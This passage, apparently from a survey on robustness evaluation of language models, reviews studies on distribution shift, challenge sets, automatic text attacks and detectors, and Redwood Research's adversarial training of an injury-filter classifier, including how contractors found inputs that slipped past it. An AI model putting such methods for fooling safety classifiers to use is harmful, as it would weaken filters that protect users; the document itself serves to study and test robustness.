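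Suppose α and γ are 1, β is 2σ and *d* is 10,000. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy has a value of 2 on the probit scale. A random shift typically changes this value by about 0.02, which changes accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. But an adversary who knows the classifier can choose the direction opposite to its weights, which lowers the value to 0 and the accuracy to 50%. The same shift would lower the accuracy of a second classifier only to 91.9% if it also started at 97.7% and its weights had an overlap of 0.3 with those of the first.

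Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can break down in this way when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. The line therefore depends on an assumption that many of the tests in earlier sections violate, because they choose inputs based on how a model handles them. In these tests, people write examples until a model fails, filters keep examples that are hard for a model, or programs search for synonyms that cause errors.

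### The same pattern in question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in language tasks. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Most of the models had trained on SQuAD. Among models trained in the same general way, the SQuAD score largely determined the average score on the other datasets. A model's size and architecture made little difference beyond that.

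To find exceptions, they measured each model's effective robustness, which is how far its out-of-distribution score is above or below the trend for models trained on all of SQuAD. For example, if those models usually score 50 F1 on another dataset when they score 80 on SQuAD, a model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 56 on the other dataset has an effective robustness of 6.

Models prompted with a few examples or none were well above the trend. The best model prompted with examples did about as well on the other datasets as the best fully trained model, although its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower. Training GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 to 1,024, raised their SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness. A developer who used SQuAD scores to choose between a prompted model and a trained one could therefore choose the worse one for other text.

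Results on individual datasets also differed from the average over all 15. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, better SQuAD scores came with smaller gains than on the other datasets. Among fully trained models, scores on DROP, which needs arithmetic, began to rise quickly once SQuAD scores passed about 70 F1.

Awadalla and colleagues also tested two adversarial training methods, RXF and FreeLB, and neither raised effective robustness. Training against small changes to the input doesn't seem to help when the test data comes from a different source than the training data, though the researchers did not test whether these models had become harder to attack.

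### Robustness as a by-product of skill

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust to rewording once it masters a task. They tested nine open models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They took 100 examples from each dataset and tested each example in 24 versions, which differed in wording, in the worked examples shown to the model, in stray characters or in how randomly the model chose its words. They counted a model as robust on an example if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

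A straight line relating performance to robustness accounted for 92.4% of the variation across models and datasets. On the film reviews, the models were right 95–97% of the time and answered consistently on 81–94% of examples. If mistakes had fallen at random across versions, the models would have answered consistently on only 33–54% of examples.

The 92.4% mainly reflects that both measures are high on easy datasets and low on hard ones, so a developer can't assume that performance indicates which of two models is more robust on the same dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in performance by one point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their performance differed by six points and their consistency by 40.

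Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That may be reasonable for everyday variation in prompts, but even the film-review results are a reason for caution. Each review has only two possible labels, so whenever a model's answers to the same review disagree, at least one is wrong. With 81–94% consistency, at least one of the 24 versions gets a wrong answer on at least 6–19% of reviews, compared with an ordinary error rate of 3–5%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to strong adversarial attacks, which they did not test.

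### Four kinds of test on newer models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, ran four kinds of test to see which old problems remained in models newer than BERT. They looked at 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets used to study robustness. They trained 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

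On 14 of the out-of-distribution pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three points on the new data. Often a small model could do this. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these pairs for further research on robustness, because they leave little room for a new method to improve the results. However, a developer's own model may not do as well as the best of the 19 models.

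Other pairs remained difficult, including almost all those for paraphrase detection and for checking claims against evidence. Even within natural language inference (NLI), models trained on MultiNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on DNLI. GLUE-X, the cross-domain collection, includes the data that models now handle well but leaves out DNLI.

Results on the challenge sets varied even more. For each set, the table shows the best score among models that got at least 85% on the ordinary test, along with that model's score on the ordinary test.

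| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Same model, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | NLI | 98.9 | 92.1 |
| HANS, constituent | NLI | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| HANS, subsequence | NLI | 70.3 | 92.2 |
| Breaking NLI (single-word changes) | NLI | 97.9 | 91.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | NLI | 66.0 | 92.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | NLI | 49.6 | 92.1 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 50.9 | 93.1 |
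| IMDb, edited reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | 96.0 |

The three parts of HANS share the same authors and vocabulary and test closely related shortcuts. Even so, a tester who ran only the overlap part could conclude that the problem was solved, although the best model on the subsequence part still got about 30% of examples wrong. Each figure comes from the best model for that row, so a single model might do worse on some rows than the table shows.

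Models with better ordinary scores tend to score better elsewhere too, but a T5-11B model that Gupta and colleagues trained on WANLI, a dataset built to have higher-quality examples, was an exception. It scored only 78.3% on the ordinary WANLI test, yet unlike models trained on older datasets, it did not lose much accuracy on any part of HANS. Better training data probably helped, but a low ordinary score also makes it easier to keep the drop small.

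### Gaps on checklists and contrast sets

All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test for identifying duplicate questions. On 53 CheckList tests for the same task, their overall accuracy was much lower and varied more, with the smallest OPT model lowest at 51%. Every model scored 95% or lower on at least 55% of these tests, and on seven of them no model scored above 60%.

Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some individual tests fell by 10% from one size to the next. The newer Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B did no better than T5-11B. The ordinary test could not have revealed this variation, because the models scored so similarly on it.

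Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets, though it had already been trained on nearly all the tasks involved. Its consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original examples, but some gap is unavoidable. Since 2020, consistency has improved a lot on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, while on BoolQ and DROP, accuracy on the ordinary test has improved without a similar gain in consistency.

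Asking the model to reason step by step did not improve its consistency on any dataset. Newer models, including Llama-2 and Tülu-2, were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average.

### From 94.9% to 6%

Gupta and colleagues also showed how much an attack success rate depends on the rules for counting successes. They ran five automatic attacks, including TextFooler, on models for NLI and for sorting news by topic. In addition to the usual definition of success, they required that the edit leave the gold label unchanged and that the edited text get past an attack detector.

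TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, used here for natural language inference, fell from 94.9% to 6%. But Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's edits, and TextFooler was not adapted to evade it. The test used only 100 examples and relied on GPT-4 to check whether the gold label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%.

The detector may account for more of the drop than the changed labels do. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the edits to NLI examples changed the correct label. If the same share of the successful attacks here changed the label, no longer counting those as successes would lower the success rate to about 57%. The detector would then have to catch almost 90% of the remaining successful attacks to lower the rate to 6%.

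Attacks not used to train the detector better show how well it works on unfamiliar edits. On NLI, it caught between 40% and 84% of valid attacks from most of the other programs, but was less effective against BAE. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which changes letters instead of words, fell by 51.5 percentage points on NLI and 20.3 on news. The detector also wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary NLI examples and 0.8% of news articles.

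This result supports Morris and colleagues' finding that published success rates count many invalid edits as successes, but it doesn't show that the models are safe with a detector in place. A fixed collection of attacks generally understates what an adversary can achieve by adapting to the defence.

Gupta and colleagues show that the four kinds of test lead to different conclusions about the state of the field. They did not run all four on the same models and tasks, so their study does not show whether a model that does better than expected on one test also does so on another.

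### Removing the effect of ordinary accuracy

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another, using eight natural language inference (NLI) datasets. A simple correlation between two tests isn't enough to answer this, because a model's scores on most tests rise together as it learns the task, even if the tests have nothing else in common.

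They therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy:

1. Train a model on one dataset and save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way.
2. Test every checkpoint on the in-distribution test and on the out-of-distribution ones.
3. For each out-of-distribution test, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference, called a residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than expected.
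5. Correlate the residuals for one test with those for another.

In symbols, if *s* is a checkpoint's in-distribution score and *f* is the fitted curve for a test, the residuals and the partial correlation between tests A and B are

$$e^{A} = s^{A} - f^{A}(s), \qquad \rho^{A,B} = \operatorname{corr}(e^{A}, e^{B})$$

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and straight lines for the curves:

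| In-distribution score | Test A: actual | Test A: expected | Residual | Test B: actual | Test B: expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| 70 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 90 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 69 | 70 | −1 |

Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.83, but the residuals have a correlation of −0.80, so checkpoints that do better than expected on test A tend to do worse than expected on test B.

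Boglioni and colleagues applied this method to two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from MultiNLI or SNLI. They found no general pattern in the partial correlations. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models.

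The accuracies also show how much the comparison between two models depends on the test. These are the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs, with chance at 50%:

| Test | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
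| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial NLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT does much better than OLMo2 on SciTail, but OLMo2 leads by an even wider margin on PAWS, so a tester who used only one of these datasets would choose the model that does worse on the other.

The accuracies are stronger evidence of disagreement than the partial correlations. Several models scored close to chance on some tests, which leaves little real variation to correlate. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a few slow drifts during training can produce a strong correlation of either sign by chance. The lack of a pattern may therefore be partly due to noise. The method compares checkpoints from the same training process, so it doesn't show whether success on one test predicts success on another across models from different developers.

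Boglioni and colleagues tested only NLI, and they could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test data. They recommend using several out-of-distribution tests. The table of accuracies supports this recommendation even without the correlations.

### Training that helps on one test and hurts on another

Another way to compare tests is to change how a model is trained and see which scores move together. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tried four changes separately: adding datasets from other sources, adding automatically edited copies of the training examples, using a training method that discourages known shortcuts, and using AFLite to remove the 90% of examples that were easiest to predict.

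They trained RoBERTa on SNLI for NLI and BERT on Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, for question answering. They made the edited tests below by applying six fixed kinds of change to ordinary test examples, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms. All scores are percentages.

| Training | NLI: ordinary | NLI: OOD | NLI: edited | Questions: ordinary | Questions: OOD | Questions: edited |
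|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| More datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Edited copies added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Shortcuts discouraged | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Easy examples removed | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Adding datasets and discouraging shortcuts each improved both kinds of robustness in both tasks, but the gains varied widely in size. Adding datasets raised out-of-distribution accuracy on questions by almost 10 points but accuracy on edited questions by only about 1.5. In NLI, most of the gains on edited examples were less than half a point, which could easily be chance.

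Removing easy examples gave the best out-of-distribution score in NLI but the worst score on edited examples. The out-of-distribution tests were HANS, parts of Naik and colleagues' stress tests and a set of diagnostic examples. The two results are less contradictory than they seem because the whole out-of-distribution gain came from HANS, where scores rose by about 18 and 17 points on two parts. Scores on the other tests hardly changed on average, so filtering seems to have made the model rely less on the shortcuts that HANS tests for, without making it better at NLI on other text.

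Filtering mostly made the model worse at the task itself, and its low score on edited examples doesn't show that it became more sensitive to edits. The original model scored about 10 points lower on edited examples than on ordinary ones, while the filtered model scored slightly higher on the edited ones. A user who may receive edited text will still get more wrong answers from the filtered model. A developer who wants to know the cause should compare each model's score on edited examples with its accuracy on ordinary ones.

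Gokhale and colleagues also ran attacks that kept modifying an example until the model failed, and counted how many times each attack had to run the model. Filtering out easy examples lowered the count from 53.6 to 51.1 in NLI and from 19.6 to 19.2 in question answering, while the other changes raised it slightly. The differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that filtering makes a model easier to attack.

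Among models trained on between 10% and 100% of a set of handwritten digit images, those with higher out-of-distribution accuracy also resisted attacks better. More data helps with many kinds of input at once, so scores on different tests tend to rise together. A change aimed at one weakness is more likely to raise only one score.

### Few ordinary failures, and the time needed to find one

The clearest comparison between performance in ordinary use and against a human adversary comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers built a system to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any characters. A language model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. The failure they cared about was an injury that the classifier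 missed.

They trained the classifier on labelled story excerpts, then, in three rounds, added examples that had fooled it. In the first round, contractors wrote these by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors edited text with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. Every version was trained on the same number of examples, so the added ones replaced ordinary story excerpts.

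They set the threshold so cautiously that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The other figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
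| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ordinary test could not distinguish the two classifiers, although one took people twice as long to fool. Their ordinary failure rates may still have differed. With two misses among 2,447 injuries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so adversarial training might have halved or doubled it without the test detecting a change. Finding those 2,447 injuries also required labelling 100,033 excerpts. Measuring how long people took to fool each classifier was a more sensitive way to compare them.

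Success against one kind of attack carried over to another. The classifier became harder to fool with the tool after each round of adversarial training, including the two rounds that did not use the tool. The final classifier resisted most examples written against earlier versions. Examples written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so adversarial training had mostly removed old failures without adding new ones.

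However, the attacks had a lot in common. The contractors worked on the same task with similar instructions, and they tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a character had died. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different strategies, they found failures with more direct descriptions of injury. The time the contractors needed was therefore a poor guide to how severe the remaining failures could be.

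Needing twenty-six minutes to find a failure would also do little to stop a determined attacker. Adversarial training made failures harder to find, which helps mainly if attackers have limited time or can make only a few attempts.

### Do hard cases near known data test extrapolation?

Ziegler and colleagues' classifier became harder to fool after training on failures, but all the examples were short pieces of fiction about injuries. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* proposes building language models that are truthful, useful and competitive with the best systems of their time, as practice for making more powerful AI safe. Commenters on the post disagree about whether results like Ziegler and colleagues' are evidence of how models perform on truly unfamiliar inputs.

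A commenter objected that such a model might work by interpolation, combining what it has learned about similar cases. It could then answer more than 90% of human questions honestly without being able to extrapolate to questions unlike any it had learned from. If a model was honest 98% of the time, developers might think they had solved 98% of the problem, when the remaining 2% contained almost all of the difficulty. The commenter also doubted that resisting malicious teenagers would do much to prepare a model for questions from a future with far more advanced technology.

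The post's author replied that the proposal already included adversarial training. Developers would look for tasks that led the model to make careless false statements and train it to do better on them, aiming to make it robust to someone searching for such tasks.

The commenter was not satisfied, because adversarial training may only find difficult examples within the existing distribution, or widen that distribution by adding labelled examples. The model would then cover more cases without getting better at those outside the distribution. The commenter agreed that failures near the training data matter, but expected ordinary machine learning research to deal with them.

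The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Models often did worse on ordinary new text than on Søgaard and colleagues' adversarial splits, which supports the objection. In McCoy and colleagues' work, training on some failures improved accuracy on one type of sentence left out of the training but lowered it on another.

A developer can test this directly by keeping one kind of input out of every round of adversarial training and testing the model on it only at the end. Success would show that training on some failures had helped with others. The result would still depend on how different the held-out inputs were from the training inputs, and the developer can only hold out kinds of input that someone has thought of.

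The commenter suggested creating artificial problems that require kinds of generalisation not found in ordinary data. Wu and colleagues' sums in base 9 are a simple example, since a model that had only learned familiar sums would get them wrong. These sums can show whether a model applies a given rule when the familiar answer is no longer right, but they can't represent future questions about technology that doesn't exist yet.
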